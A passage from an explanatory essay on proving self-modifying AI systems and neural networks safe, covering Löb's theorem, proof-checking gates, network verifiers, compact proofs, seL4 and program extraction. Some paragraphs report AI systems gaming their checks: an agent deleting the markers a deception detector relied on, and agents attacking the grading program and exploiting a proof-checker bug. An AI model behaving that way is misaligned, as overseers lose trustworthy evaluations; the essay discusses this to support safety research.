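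The same difficulty affects a machine that edits its own code. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that such a machine cannot affirm the soundness even of its present reasoning, so keeping the same logic after the rewrite doesn't help. Schmidhuber argues that a proof of one rewrite automatically covers all the later rewrites it leads to. A valid proof would have to cover them, but if those rewrites depend on further proofs from the same axioms, the machine may need to assume that whatever the axioms prove is true. His optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, which the machine cannot prove from those axioms.

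Similar trouble arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) derives Löb's theorem for any agent that believes what follows from its beliefs, believes that it has those beliefs, and believes whatever its logic proves, provided that sentences can refer to themselves. Standard logics of knowledge meet these three conditions and also assume that whatever an agent knows is true. Combined with Löb's theorem, that assumption makes every statement provable, including false ones. The paper proposes two logics that avoid the theorem, but any such logic has to weaken one of the three conditions or restrict self-reference.

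### Ways round the obstacle

One approach is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T₁ be T plus the axiom that whatever T proves is true, let T₂ make the same addition to T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₅ can approve a successor that reasons in T₄, because T₅ contains the axiom that whatever T₄ proves is true. After five handovers, the successor reasons in T and cannot approve another successor this way. Starting at T₁₀₀₀ allows a thousand rewrites, but each version can prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also built two endless sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen strength.

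An endless chain of agents that each trust the next can fail in a different way, known as the procrastination paradox. Suppose the goal is for some agent to eventually press a button. If each agent can prove that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed, each can leave the job to the next, and nobody ever presses it. A specification that something must never happen avoids this problem, since every agent has to meet it while running.

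Another approach is to use probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. Roughly, it learns to trust its future judgement. If it assumes that it will later give a statement a probability of at least 90%, it gives the statement about that probability now. But this holds only in the limit, and nobody can calculate in general when it takes effect.

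A high probability is also weaker than a proof. If each rewrite independently has a 0.1% chance of introducing a fatal fault, the chance of making a thousand rewrites without one is about 37%. Over an endless series of rewrites, the risk per rewrite would have to keep falling fast enough for the sum of all the risks to stay small.

Demski and colleagues sketch theorems about when an agent that maximises expected utility would have no reason to change its later choices. Such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if it fixes its response to every possible situation in one computation and its results depend only on its outward behaviour. They find this unsatisfying because no version of the agent has to trust another, and because a powerful agent couldn't work out all its choices in advance.

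An agent that decides one action at a time may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it presses a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5, and one of each pays nothing. If the agent expects its other self to choose red, it will also choose red and get $5 instead of $10. The paper's first theorem for such agents assumes that these coordination failures don't occur, an assumption it calls "bold and unjustifiable". Even a theorem without that assumption would show only that the agent keeps its design. Someone would still have to show that the design was safe to begin with.

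### Predicting whether safety survives a rewrite

An outside observer could also try to predict whether a machine's next version will be safe. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can do this for every machine. He models self-modification as a procedure that takes the text of one program and returns the text of the next.

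For example, suppose the specification requires a program to answer every numbered question with a number below 100, and the rewriting step depends on the current version's answer to question 0. If that answer is 50, the next version answers 1,000 to every question. Otherwise, the next version gives each question k the answer that the current version gives question k + 1.

Take any program S and build a second program that responds to every question by running S to the end and then answering 50. If S stops, the second program meets the specification but its successor doesn't. If S never stops, neither the second program nor its successor answers anything, so both fail. Anyone who could always tell whether the rewriting step preserves a program's status, safe or unsafe, could therefore solve the halting problem. Gumbau Mezquita derives the general result from Rice's theorem. The result applies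 when the step's effect depends only on what the current program computes, the step turns at least one safe program unsafe, and a program that never answers counts as unsafe both before and after the step.

He concludes that nobody can certify lasting safety unless the system has stopped changing what it computes, and that such a system is no longer general. But the theorem rules out only a method that works for every machine, and the rewriting step just described provides a counterexample to his conclusion. The first program answers question k with the k-th digit of π, its successor answers with digit k + 1, the next with digit k + 2, and so on. No two versions compute the same function, because the digits of π never settle into a repeating pattern. Every answer is a single digit, so it is below 100 and never triggers the harmful rewrite. A short induction therefore certifies this machine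 for ever, although it never stops changing.

Gumbau Mezquita also rejects the proposal by Melo and colleagues to restrict AI to finite machines that always halt. He accepts that exhaustive search can settle whether one fixed finite machine is safe, but argues that a general AI needs a guarantee for every finite configuration it might turn into. He appeals to Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the sentences of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. The proof represents a computation as a finite grid, with time along one side and memory along the other, and constructs a sentence that some finite grid satisfies exactly when the computation stops.

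The theorem applies only if the structures can be arbitrarily large. A machine confined to a terabyte of memory has finitely many possible versions, however often it rewrites itself, so the question is intractable but not undecidable. Gumbau Mezquita compares it with chess, which has about 10⁴⁴ positions. A machine that acquires more hardware has no such fixed limit, and Schmidhuber imagines a Gödel machine spending ten years of a hundred-year life building itself faster computers. Even then, one proof can cover every size. The induction about π, for example, doesn't depend on how much memory the machine has.

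Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a second AI could not supply the missing guarantee, because any supervisor able to audit a general AI must be equally general and so would need a supervisor of its own. This is plausible if the supervisor has to work out for itself what the machine will do. But a supervisor that only checks proofs, such as the 300-line Metamath checker, can be far simpler than the machine.

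### A gate that admits only proven successors

Such a checker could control self-modification. Suppose a small fixed program, the gate, controls which version of a machine runs. Any version may propose a successor, but the gate installs it only if it comes with a proof in T that the successor's own outputs will never break the specification. Otherwise the present version keeps running.

The safety argument uses the invariant that the gate is intact and the running version has a valid proof. Designers make this true at the start, and each replacement preserves it. If T proves only true statements of this kind, no version ever breaks the specification. The Löbian obstacle doesn't arise, because a version's proof has to cover only what that version does while it runs. It need not show that later versions will reason correctly, since the gate will check them. Anyone proving the whole arrangement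 safe must assume that T is sound, but they can state this openly as part of the trusted base.

The drawback is that the machine can't improve the gate. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* mentions this kind of restriction on which parts of its source code a machine may rewrite. People could still replace the checker or adopt a stronger theory, but they would have to justify the change themselves. The specification must also forbid any version of the machine from tampering with the gate or starting copies elsewhere. To prove that no version will do either, designers need an accurate model of the hardware and network, which again raises Yampolskiy's worry about code stored outside the machine.

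Gumbau Mezquita's theorem does not apply to this machine, because its rewriting step never turns a certified version into an unsafe one. He makes the same point about a machine limited to a fixed list of permitted changes. But he denies that attaching proofs solves the problem, arguing that nothing guarantees re-certification works in general. That guarantee isn't necessary, because the gate can keep the old version when a proof is missing. He is right that the machine has to wait for the check, since a new version that starts work before the gate has finished acts for a time without a certificate.

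The gate will sometimes reject a good successor. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows how to construct a successor that defeats any automatic gate meant to accept every improvement and nothing else. The successor runs the gate on its own code, then does the job badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way. Adding randomness to the gate doesn't remove the problem, and hiding the gate's code only makes such a successor harder to build.

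Moser and colleagues add that a proof-checking gate misses infinitely many real improvements. In their example, an improvement is a new version that stops and outputs 1 when the old version doesn't. Proving this requires showing that the old version never does so, and no sound theory can prove every true statement of that kind. However, a gate could require only a proof that the new version outputs 1. A record of the run would prove it, so this gate would miss no improvements, though it would sometimes swap one good version for another. Schmidhuber offers a similar relaxation, in which a rewrite only has to be no worse than the present code.

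This shortcut doesn't work for safety specifications such as "valve 3 never opens", which cover infinitely many cases. By Pérez-Acle's theorem, the gate must therefore reject some safe successors, though rejecting the contrived ones in his proof does no harm.

A larger drawback is that the proof requirement would reject useful successors for which nobody can find a proof. Schmidhuber says humans "cannot do much either" about improvements without a proof, but people routinely adopt unproven improvements because they work well in tests, as when a new neural network outperforms the old one. The same requirement would apply to networks and hand-written code, but it would probably rule out far more networks, because training supplies no reasons that could guide a proof.

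### Testing instead of proof

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) dropped the requirement of proof in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. Their system keeps an archive of coding agents, each made of ordinary program code around a language model. It picks an agent from the archive, and that agent edits its own code to produce a new agent. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it still works as a coding agent. Keeping weaker agents lets the system return to ideas that improve performance only after further changes. The language model's weights stay the same.

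Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Useful changes included better tools for viewing and editing files. None of these changes required a proof, whereas a Gödel machine would have had to find one before making any of them.

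The same study shows a weakness of relying on tests. In one experiment, the researchers set the system to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used their tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detector relied on.

Scores can also mislead when no agent tampers with the test. Moser and colleagues describe a machine that initially solves ten tasks correctly, but too slowly to pass any of them on a test with a time limit, so it scores 0. Each rewrite makes the machine fast enough to pass one task but breaks another. After five rewrites, its score has risen from 0 to 5, but the number of tasks it can solve given enough time has fallen from 10 to 5. A test with a longer limit would reveal the loss, so they recommend running one occasionally. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026), a survey of self-improving systems, lists self-confirming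 loops among the characteristic failures of these systems.

Designers could combine the two methods by testing whether a successor is more capable and requiring a proof only that it meets the safety specification. The machine could then adopt a better successor even if nobody could prove it was better. But if the specification depends on what a trained network inside the successor does, the machine would still need a proof about that network.

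## What has been proved about trained networks

Training a neural network does not make it impossible to prove things about it. Researchers have proved properties of many individual networks without first explaining what their weights do. Some of the best-known proofs are about networks designed to prevent aircraft collisions.

### Collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft

ACAS Xu advises an unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes near. It originally looked up its advice in a table of about 2 gigabytes. To save memory, engineers trained 45 small neural networks, totaling less than 3 megabytes, to replace the table. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network's inputs vary continuously, so a network could still give bad advice in a case between any two that were tested.

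In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues looked for proofs instead. Each network takes five numbers: the intruder's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice, "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side, and recommends the one with the lowest score. The network has six layers between input and output, with 300 units in total. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative total with zero, an operation called ReLU.

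The Reluplex program writes the network and the opposite of the desired property as one set of equations and inequalities, then searches for an input that satisfies them all. Any such input is a counterexample. If the program shows that none exists, the property holds for all the infinitely many inputs it covers.

Katz and colleagues proved two properties for 42 of the networks. Both require that the advice is never "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead. Proving one took about eight hours for all 42 networks, and proving the other took three and a half. They proved another property, about the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower, for 41 networks in about four and a half days, but ran out of time on the other four. One property of a single network took fifty hours. When the vertical separation is large and the previous advice was "weak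 left", a network should repeat that advice or report no conflict, but Reluplex found an input for which it did neither, so that property was false and could not be proved.

Katz and colleagues could state these properties exactly because every input is a physical quantity and the old table showed what the advice should be. But proving the properties doesn't prove that aircraft following the advice will never collide. That proof would need a world model of how both aircraft move, and they leave it to future work.

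### Why 300 units can take days

Checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Katz and colleagues show. This means that the problem is NP-hard, although anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly. A tiny network shows where the difficulty comes from:

$$h_1=\max(0,x),\qquad h_2=\max(0,-x),\qquad y=h_1+h_2$$

Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and the specification is that y never exceeds 1.5. The specification holds, because y is the absolute value of x and so never exceeds 1. The crudest method of proof, interval bounds, calculates the range of each unit separately. h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so the method shows only that y is at most 2, which is too weak to prove the specification. The bound is loose because the method allows for both units being 1 at once, although h₁ is 1 only when x = 1 and h₂ is 1 only when x = −1.

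Splitting into cases solves the problem. If x is zero or more, then h₂ = 0 and y = x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, then h₁ = 0 and y = −x, which is also at most 1. So y never exceeds 1.5. But each unit that could be on either side of zero doubles the number of cases, so n undecided units can require 2ⁿ cases. For 300 units that is about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex needed far fewer because fixing about a tenth of the units often determined all the rest, though one property still took 1.5 million splits.

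Verifiers can often avoid splitting by using straight lines as bounds. For x between −1 and 1, h₁ is at most (1 + x)/2 and h₂ is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and gives y ≤ 1. Unlike interval bounds, they account for h₁ and h₂ depending on the same x.

For lower bounds, the verifier can choose among lines, since h₁ ≥ ax and h₂ ≥ −bx for any a and b from 0 to 1. Choosing a = 1 and b = 0 gives y ≥ x, which shows only that y ≥ −1. Choosing a = b gives y ≥ 0, which is exact. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent, which is essentially the method used to train networks, except that it maximizes instead of minimizing. Any slope in the allowed range gives a valid bound, so a poor choice at worst makes the proof fail. Over many layers, the gaps between the lines and the true values add up, and the verifier still has to split cases.

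### What verifiers could prove in 2026

Researchers compare verifiers every year on a shared set of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that α,β-CROWN came first. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It was also one of three tools to settle all 186 ACAS Xu problems, each within a limit of 116 seconds. These include the problems on which Reluplex ran out of time in 2017. The improvement comes from both faster hardware and better methods.

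The problems cover more than aircraft. A selection of α,β-CROWN's results gives an idea of the range:

| What the network does | Weights | Inputs that vary | Property | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | Right advice in stated situations | 186 of 186 |
| Certifies that a controller is safe | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | System stays in a safe region | 12 of 12 |
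| Predicts values for databases and video streaming | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | Errors stay within bounds, larger inputs give larger outputs | 194 of 194 |
| Generates pictures of a vehicle ahead | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | Vehicle appears at about the requested distance | 20 of 21 |
| Classifies pictures into 100 types | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Tiny changes to pixels don't change the label | 160 of 200 |

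The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest image generator has far more weights than any of the classifiers, but only five of its inputs vary, and α,β-CROWN settled all but one of the problems about generators.

The second row of the table is the closest to what a proof about an AI agent would need. A controller acts repeatedly, so checking one pass through the network is not enough. The designers train a second network to mark out a region of safe states, and the verifier proves that no step leads out of that region. This is an invariant, like the one that keeps x between 0 and 10 in the min program, but it is learned through training. The proof covers any number of steps, but it depends on the equations describing the system's motion. In a related problem about a small drone, those equations are themselves a neural network trained to approximate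 the drone's motion, so a proof about the real drone has to assume that the approximation is good.

Training can also make networks easier to verify, though it usually lowers their accuracy. Konstantin Kaulen contributed image classifiers trained for this purpose. One of them labels 83.5% of test pictures correctly, and for 66.0% of pictures α,β-CROWN can prove that the label stays correct if every pixel changes by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. When the same architecture is trained to resist changes of 8 steps, the figures fall to 57.2% and 35.5%. Even for classifiers trained this way, 5% of the checks did not finish within 1,000 seconds.

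These networks are far smaller than frontier models. Language models use an architecture called the transformer, and the competition's two transformers for classifying images have about 70,000 weights each. Their designers had to make them shallow and narrow, and the models label only about 60% of pictures correctly. The largest openly available language models have about a trillion weights, more than ten million times as many.

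The properties are also much narrower. A proof that a label survives tiny changes to one picture applies only to that picture, whereas a proof that a language model never helps with a cyberattack would have to cover every prompt. The competition includes one set of problems about chatbots, in which a small network sorts sentences, for example by whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. An existing language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. Researchers generate rewordings of a sentence and draw a box around all the resulting lists, and the verifier proves that the small network gives the same answer for every point in the box. The proof doesn't cover the language model or rewordings that land outside the box.

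The verdicts themselves may also be unreliable. The organisers counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, as wrong or missing a required counterexample, against one from α,β-CROWN. Vibecheck came second with no such answers, although its developers built it in two months by having an AI system write the code. Many verifiers model the network with exact real numbers, but the network runs on rounded ones, so a verdict very close to the limit may not hold on the real machine. The competition also doesn't yet require proofs that a small independent checker could confirm, so anyone relying on a verdict has to trust the whole verifier. Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a longer-term goal.

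### Shorter proofs from understanding the mechanism

None of these verifiers requires an understanding of why a network works, but that understanding can make a proof much shorter. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using very small transformers that take four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They trained 151 of these from different random starting points. Each has about 8,300 weights and is right about 99.92% of the time.

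Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out a network's algorithm from its weights. In a transformer, a mechanism called attention sets how much the output draws on each input. These models use a simple algorithm. They give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copy whatever they attend to. A 63 therefore gets about 40 times as much attention as a 60, and the model outputs 63.

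Gross and colleagues wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies that use this understanding to different degrees. Each one proves a lower bound on a model's accuracy. The simplest runs the model on all 16.8 million possible inputs, which gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations.

A second strategy uses the structure of attention. To prove that the model gets the input 5, 17, 60, 22 right, it is enough to check that it gets right the inputs in which the numbers other than the largest and the last are all the same. In this case, those inputs contain only 60, 22 and 5, or only 60, 22 and 17. This reduces the work to about 34 million operations and proves an accuracy of 95.3% on average. The shortest strategies also use the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of a number. They need only about 2 million operations, but the better ones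 prove an accuracy of about 70%, and others prove 30% or less.

Strategies that used more of the mechanism had shorter proofs. The proven accuracy was also higher for models that followed the described mechanism more closely, even when the proofs were equally long. Both findings suggest that a good explanation makes a short proof possible.

The accuracy drops because the explanation doesn't cover everything in the weights. The hardest inputs resemble 63, 62, 62, 62, where three wrong numbers share the attention. By Gross and colleagues' average figures, 63 gets about 53% of the attention and the three 62s together get 47%. After copying, the score for 63 is ahead by about 1.5. But a direct path from input to output, which plays no part in the explanation, contributes amounts of around 2.5 to the scores. These contributions rarely change the answer in practice, but a proof has to allow for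 the possibility unless it includes a detailed analysis of them.

The problem grows with the size of the network. Suppose a calculation adds up 1,000 unexplained amounts, each between −0.1 and 0.1. If they are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 2. But a proof that uses only the range of each amount has to allow for a total of 100. When Gross and colleagues simplified three successive matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the accuracy they could prove was close to zero. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel.

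A proof of average accuracy is also weaker than a proof of safety, which has to cover every input. A proven accuracy of 95.3% allows almost 800,000 wrong answers out of 16.8 million. The same method could prove that a model never breaks a rule only if the proven figure were exactly 100%. A typical model here makes some mistakes, so nobody can prove that it always finds the largest number.

Later work has extended the method to slightly harder tasks. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes useful bounds for transformers trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) and for networks trained on more general group operations. Here too, more detailed explanations gave better bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs mainly for grading explanations, since a vague or mistaken explanation gives a weak bound or a long proof.

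According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features*, the main obstacle to extending these proofs to larger models is that people have written them all by hand. The paper proposes building the proof from a crosscoder, a second network trained to represent the first one's activity as a combination of recurring features that several layers share. This could automate the explanation. But a crosscoder only approximates the network, so a proof would still have to bound the difference between the two, which is another unexplained remainder.

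### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that does theoretical research on AI safety, also wants to combine interpretability with formal verification, but without requiring proof. It uses heuristic arguments, which treat unexplained parts of a network as unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise. This gives an estimate that anyone can recompute from the weights and the argument, but not a guarantee.

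The network with h₁ and h₂ shows how this works. Suppose x comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each unit then averages about 0.40, so y averages about 0.80. Adding the averages is exact even when the units are related. For the variance of y, a first estimate that assumes h₁ and h₂ are unrelated gives 0.68. Taking into account that the two units are never positive at the same time corrects this to the true value of 0.36. A larger network needs many such corrections, and researchers are trying to find the ones that matter.

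The main use would be to estimate the chance of a rare disaster. *Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center, gives an example in which an AI model's output is catastrophic if three conditions all hold. If each has a one-in-a-million chance and they are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Random testing would take about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate this, but someone who knows about the three conditions could estimate each chance separately with a few million runs in total. However, the result depends heavily on independence. If one unusual phrase in a prompt makes all three conditions true together, the real chance could be as high as one in a million, which is a trillion times the estimate.

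The center's central conjecture is that, for any network, there is an explanation that lets an algorithm do at least as well as random testing in the same time. Averaging 1/ε² random runs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output, so the algorithm has to satisfy

$$(\text{estimate}-\text{true average})^2 \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\text{output})$$

without taking longer than those runs would. The explanation could pass this test by simply stating the answer, so the full version of the conjecture asks for many different averages about the same network.

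The algorithm also has to be mechanistic, a term the center has not defined precisely. Roughly, it must draw conclusions from the network's structure and not from a sample of its behaviour. Suppose a network outputs 1 on all hundred inputs tried. The sample suggests that it always outputs 1, but a mechanistic algorithm draws no conclusion about other inputs until it has an explanation of why the network should behave the same way on them.

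The center expects that such an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, which is acceptable if only an algorithm has to use it. It hopes to build the explanation alongside the network, updating it at each training step. If finding the explanation took as long as training, the cost of development would roughly double, but the network would keep its full capability.

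So far the Alignment Research Center has results mainly for much simpler cases. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* studies networks with random weights, before any training. The algorithm tracks an approximate distribution of values through the layers without running the network. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It could sometimes also estimate the probability of events a hundred times too rare for sampling to detect, with an error under 30%. It works less well on deep networks.

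The Alignment Research Center says its methods rely on the weights being random and don't yet work on trained networks. Training makes particular combinations of units matter, and the algorithm would need to identify which ones to follow. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better algorithms, but again for random networks. In *Returning to ARC*, the center's new executive director calls the research agenda "an ambitious bet".

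Training itself makes a network's overall behaviour harder to estimate. Nobody chose the weights of a random network or a trained one for a reason, but the random network's behaviour is fairly easy to estimate because its weights are unrelated. Training creates useful structure that an estimate has to take into account.

Even a successful estimate would be an average over some distribution of inputs, and an attacker can choose unusual ones. The center plans to deal with this by searching for distributions that make catastrophe more likely and training the model against them. That could make a system much safer, but it wouldn't rule out a catastrophic input the search missed.

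### Networks with a known program

One way to find out what blocks a proof is to build a transformer without training it. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns a human-readable program into transformer weights. This network has the same architecture as a trained one, but its designers know exactly what each part is for.

To make a network that finds the largest of four numbers, a designer could choose weights that give each number about 148 times as much attention as the number one below it, and that copy the attended numbers exactly. The largest number then always gets at least 148/(148 + 3) of the attention, or 98%. The others share at most 2%, so the network gives the right answer for every possible input. This three-sentence proof covers all 16.8 million inputs and, with the same weights, still works for lists of more than a hundred numbers. Rounding errors on a real machine would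 be far too small to affect a lead of 96 percentage points.

The trained models use nearly the same algorithm, but their margins on the hardest inputs are small and their weights contain many other small effects. These properties, rather than the transformer architecture, make the proof difficult. Training leaves them in place when its objective doesn't reward wide margins or the removal of unused effects. Training does not always prevent a proof, since ACAS Xu's networks are also trained.

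Like the program that tests Goldbach's conjecture, a network can be completely transparent and still be hard to prove anything about. One set of problems in the competition that Ladner and colleagues report contains networks that Edoardo Manino built directly from logical formulas with up to 100 variables. Every weight is there for a reason. The question is whether any combination of true and false values satisfies the formula, and in the worst case every known method may have to search through an enormous number of the 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Another set uses a tool that rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify, so the difficulty can also come from how a function is written down.

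Size matters mainly when there is no explanation of the network to shorten the proof. Running a model on every input quickly becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows, while the proof about attention hardly changes. The most plausible obstacle for large trained networks is therefore the lack of a short explanation, which nobody has at the start because the networks were trained. The same obstacle could arise without training if someone compiled a program into a network and then deleted the program. The short proof would still exist, but a person who had only the weights might never find it. Results from cryptography also limit what anyone can learn by inspecting a network, even if they can read every weight.

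Compiled transformers can't show whether a frontier model has a short explanation, because they only do things that someone already knows how to program. *Tracr* says that "we will likely never compile fully featured language models" with its method. Large language models may rely on compact algorithms that researchers haven't found yet, or much of their ability may consist of billions of separate facts and exceptions, which would require long proofs even in a hand-written system. Researchers are looking for shorter explanations by extracting programs from trained networks and by training sparse transformers, which have few enough connections for people to trace.

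## Verified software, and extracting a network's knowledge into it

Engineers can prove far more about a program if they design it with the proof in mind. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs may use which parts of memory. In 2009 its developers finished a machine-checked proof that its C code behaves exactly as specified. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, the kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof covers 7,500 of the C lines and is 200,000 lines long.

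The whole project took about 25 person-years. Writing the kernel took a little over two and the proof took about twenty, including nine spent on tools and methods that other projects could reuse. The developers estimated that a second kernel of this kind would take about eight person-years, roughly twice the effort of building an ordinary kernel with no proof.

### What the seL4 proof covers

The specification describes what the kernel does but leaves many details open. For example, it lets the kernel pick any ready program to run next. In a second, more detailed description, the kernel chooses by searching a set of queues from the highest priority down. The C code carries out this search with pointers and arrays. The developers proved that the C code follows the detailed description, and that the detailed description follows the specification.

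Both proofs have the same form. Let s be a state of the more concrete version, σ a state of the more abstract one, and R a relation that pairs states representing the same situation. The developers showed that whenever the concrete version takes a step, the abstract version allows a matching one:

$$R(\sigma,s)\ \text{and}\ s\to s'\ \Longrightarrow\ \text{there is a } \sigma' \text{ with } \sigma\to\sigma'\ \text{and}\ R(\sigma',s')$$

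By induction, the C code never does anything the specification forbids. Most of the work went into more than 150 invariants, such as the rule that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the right type. The proof assumes nothing about how programs running on the kernel behave, so it also holds when they are malicious.

Verification uncovered 144 defects in the C code, in addition to the 16 already found through student projects and work on a version for another processor. Most were simple mistakes. For example, one processor's interrupt controller returns 255 to signal that no interrupt is waiting, but the code checked for zero in one place.

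The developers also had to design the kernel to suit the proof, so they moved device drivers out of it, allowed interruptions only at a few chosen points, and avoided some features of C that are hard to reason about. These choices slowed the kernel only a little. Its fast version of sending a message from one program to another took 224 processor cycles, against 206 for a similar kernel with hand-tuned assembly code, though that version was not yet part of the verified code. Later changes could take a lot of work to verify. One new feature affected less than 5% of the code, but verifying the kernel again took about a person-year. A system that changes every day would need proofs that take much less work.

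The original proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware worked correctly. The developers have since added an automatic check of the compiled program, and seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* explains that nobody needs to trust the compiler on processors where this check is available. For some configurations, they have also proved that the kernel stops one application from changing another's data, taking its resources or obtaining its private information without permission. These security proofs hold only if someone has set up the permissions correctly.

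The developers of seL4 report that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since 2009, despite years of testing and use. Over the same period, people found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, including the start-up code and the parts that rely on assumptions about hardware. This is the developers' own account, but it is good evidence that proofs about real software can work. The defects in the unverified code also show why the trusted base matters.

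### When the verifier is wrong

The program that checks a proof is also part of the trusted base. Kang and Kim describe the release of Lean that fixed three faults in its proof checker, and an earlier one, version 4.32.1, that fixed a fault found with the help of an OpenAI model. All four faults could undermine soundness, the guarantee that Lean accepts only valid proofs.

A single false theorem is enough to ruin a verifier. Suppose it accepts a proof that 0 = 1, and let n be the number of times a program opens valve 3. Then

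$$n = n\times 1 = n\times 0 = 0,$$

so the program never opens the valve. The same argument "proves" this of a program that opens the valve every second.

The faults were in Lean's code, not in the logic it implements. A verifier can fail by misapplying a sound logic or by correctly applying an inconsistent one. Kang and Kim point out that a proof of safety needs only a consistent logic. Suppose the logic proved a program safe, but some run of the program did harm. Tracing that run step by step would give a proof in the same logic that the harm occurs, so the logic would contradict itself. Every proof in the logic relies on the assumption that it is consistent, which mathematicians have studied for about a century for the standard theories.

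Kang and Kim list three ways to guard against a faulty verifier: checking each proof again with an independent verifier, proving the verifier correct in another theory, or keeping it small enough for people to inspect. These precautions matter more when an AI writes the proofs, because an AI that searches for anything the verifier will accept may find a bug instead of a proof, as OpenAI's agent did with Lean. During the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents attacked the program that graded their work before anything else. A proof that exploits a bug in one verifier would probably fail in a second one that shares none of its code.

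### Learning with a network and running a program

People worked out every algorithm in seL4 themselves. They don't know how to write a program that translates or holds a conversation as well as a trained network does. Tegmark and Omohundro propose that networks should discover such algorithms and that developers should then deploy them as ordinary code with a proof attached. They divide the work into four steps:

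1. An AI discovers the algorithm and the knowledge it needs.
2. People write the specification, with AI helping them to spot omissions.
3. An AI writes code to meet the specification.
4. An AI proves that the code meets it.

A small verifier, which no AI may write, then checks the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro also want secure hardware that runs only code with a valid proof.

They expect this not to reduce performance, because a trained network is only one way of carrying out a computation. They write, "The black box helps for learning, not for execution." If they are right, an equally good program could replace the network.

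When Gross and colleagues proved properties of small transformers, their proofs had to allow for every unexplained effect in the weights. Extraction would avoid this problem if developers deployed only the extracted code and discarded the weights. The code wouldn't need to behave exactly like the network, as long as it met the specification.

Tegmark and Omohundro go further and argue that no approach without proofs can be safe enough. They cite Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every model of a theory can be proved in that theory. Since a computer has only finitely many states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find. This is right in principle for a finite machine, but the shortest proof might be too long for anyone to write down. The machine would then still be safe, with no violation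 for an attacker to find, but nobody could be sure of that in advance.

There are two ways to get the code. A system could write down what it knows, as scientists do when they turn their understanding of falling objects into equations. Or a second system could extract the algorithm from the first one's weights. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that the first way may work only for systems about as intelligent as people, which some researchers think would be too late.

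### Reading programs out of small networks

In *Opening the AI black box* (2024), Michaud, Liao and colleagues tried the second way with a program called MIPS. MIPS trains recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a set of numbers, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. It looks for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly, then simplifies that network's weights and examines the hidden states that occur as the network runs.

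For the task of adding two binary numbers, 10,000 hidden states fell into just four tight clusters. Two bits have four possible combinations, so MIPS tried every way of matching the clusters to pairs of bits and kept the one that gave the shortest program. One bit turned out to be the next digit of the answer and the other was the carry. With its variables renamed, the core of the resulting Python program is:

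```
digit = carry ^ s ^ t
carry = carry + s + t > 1
```

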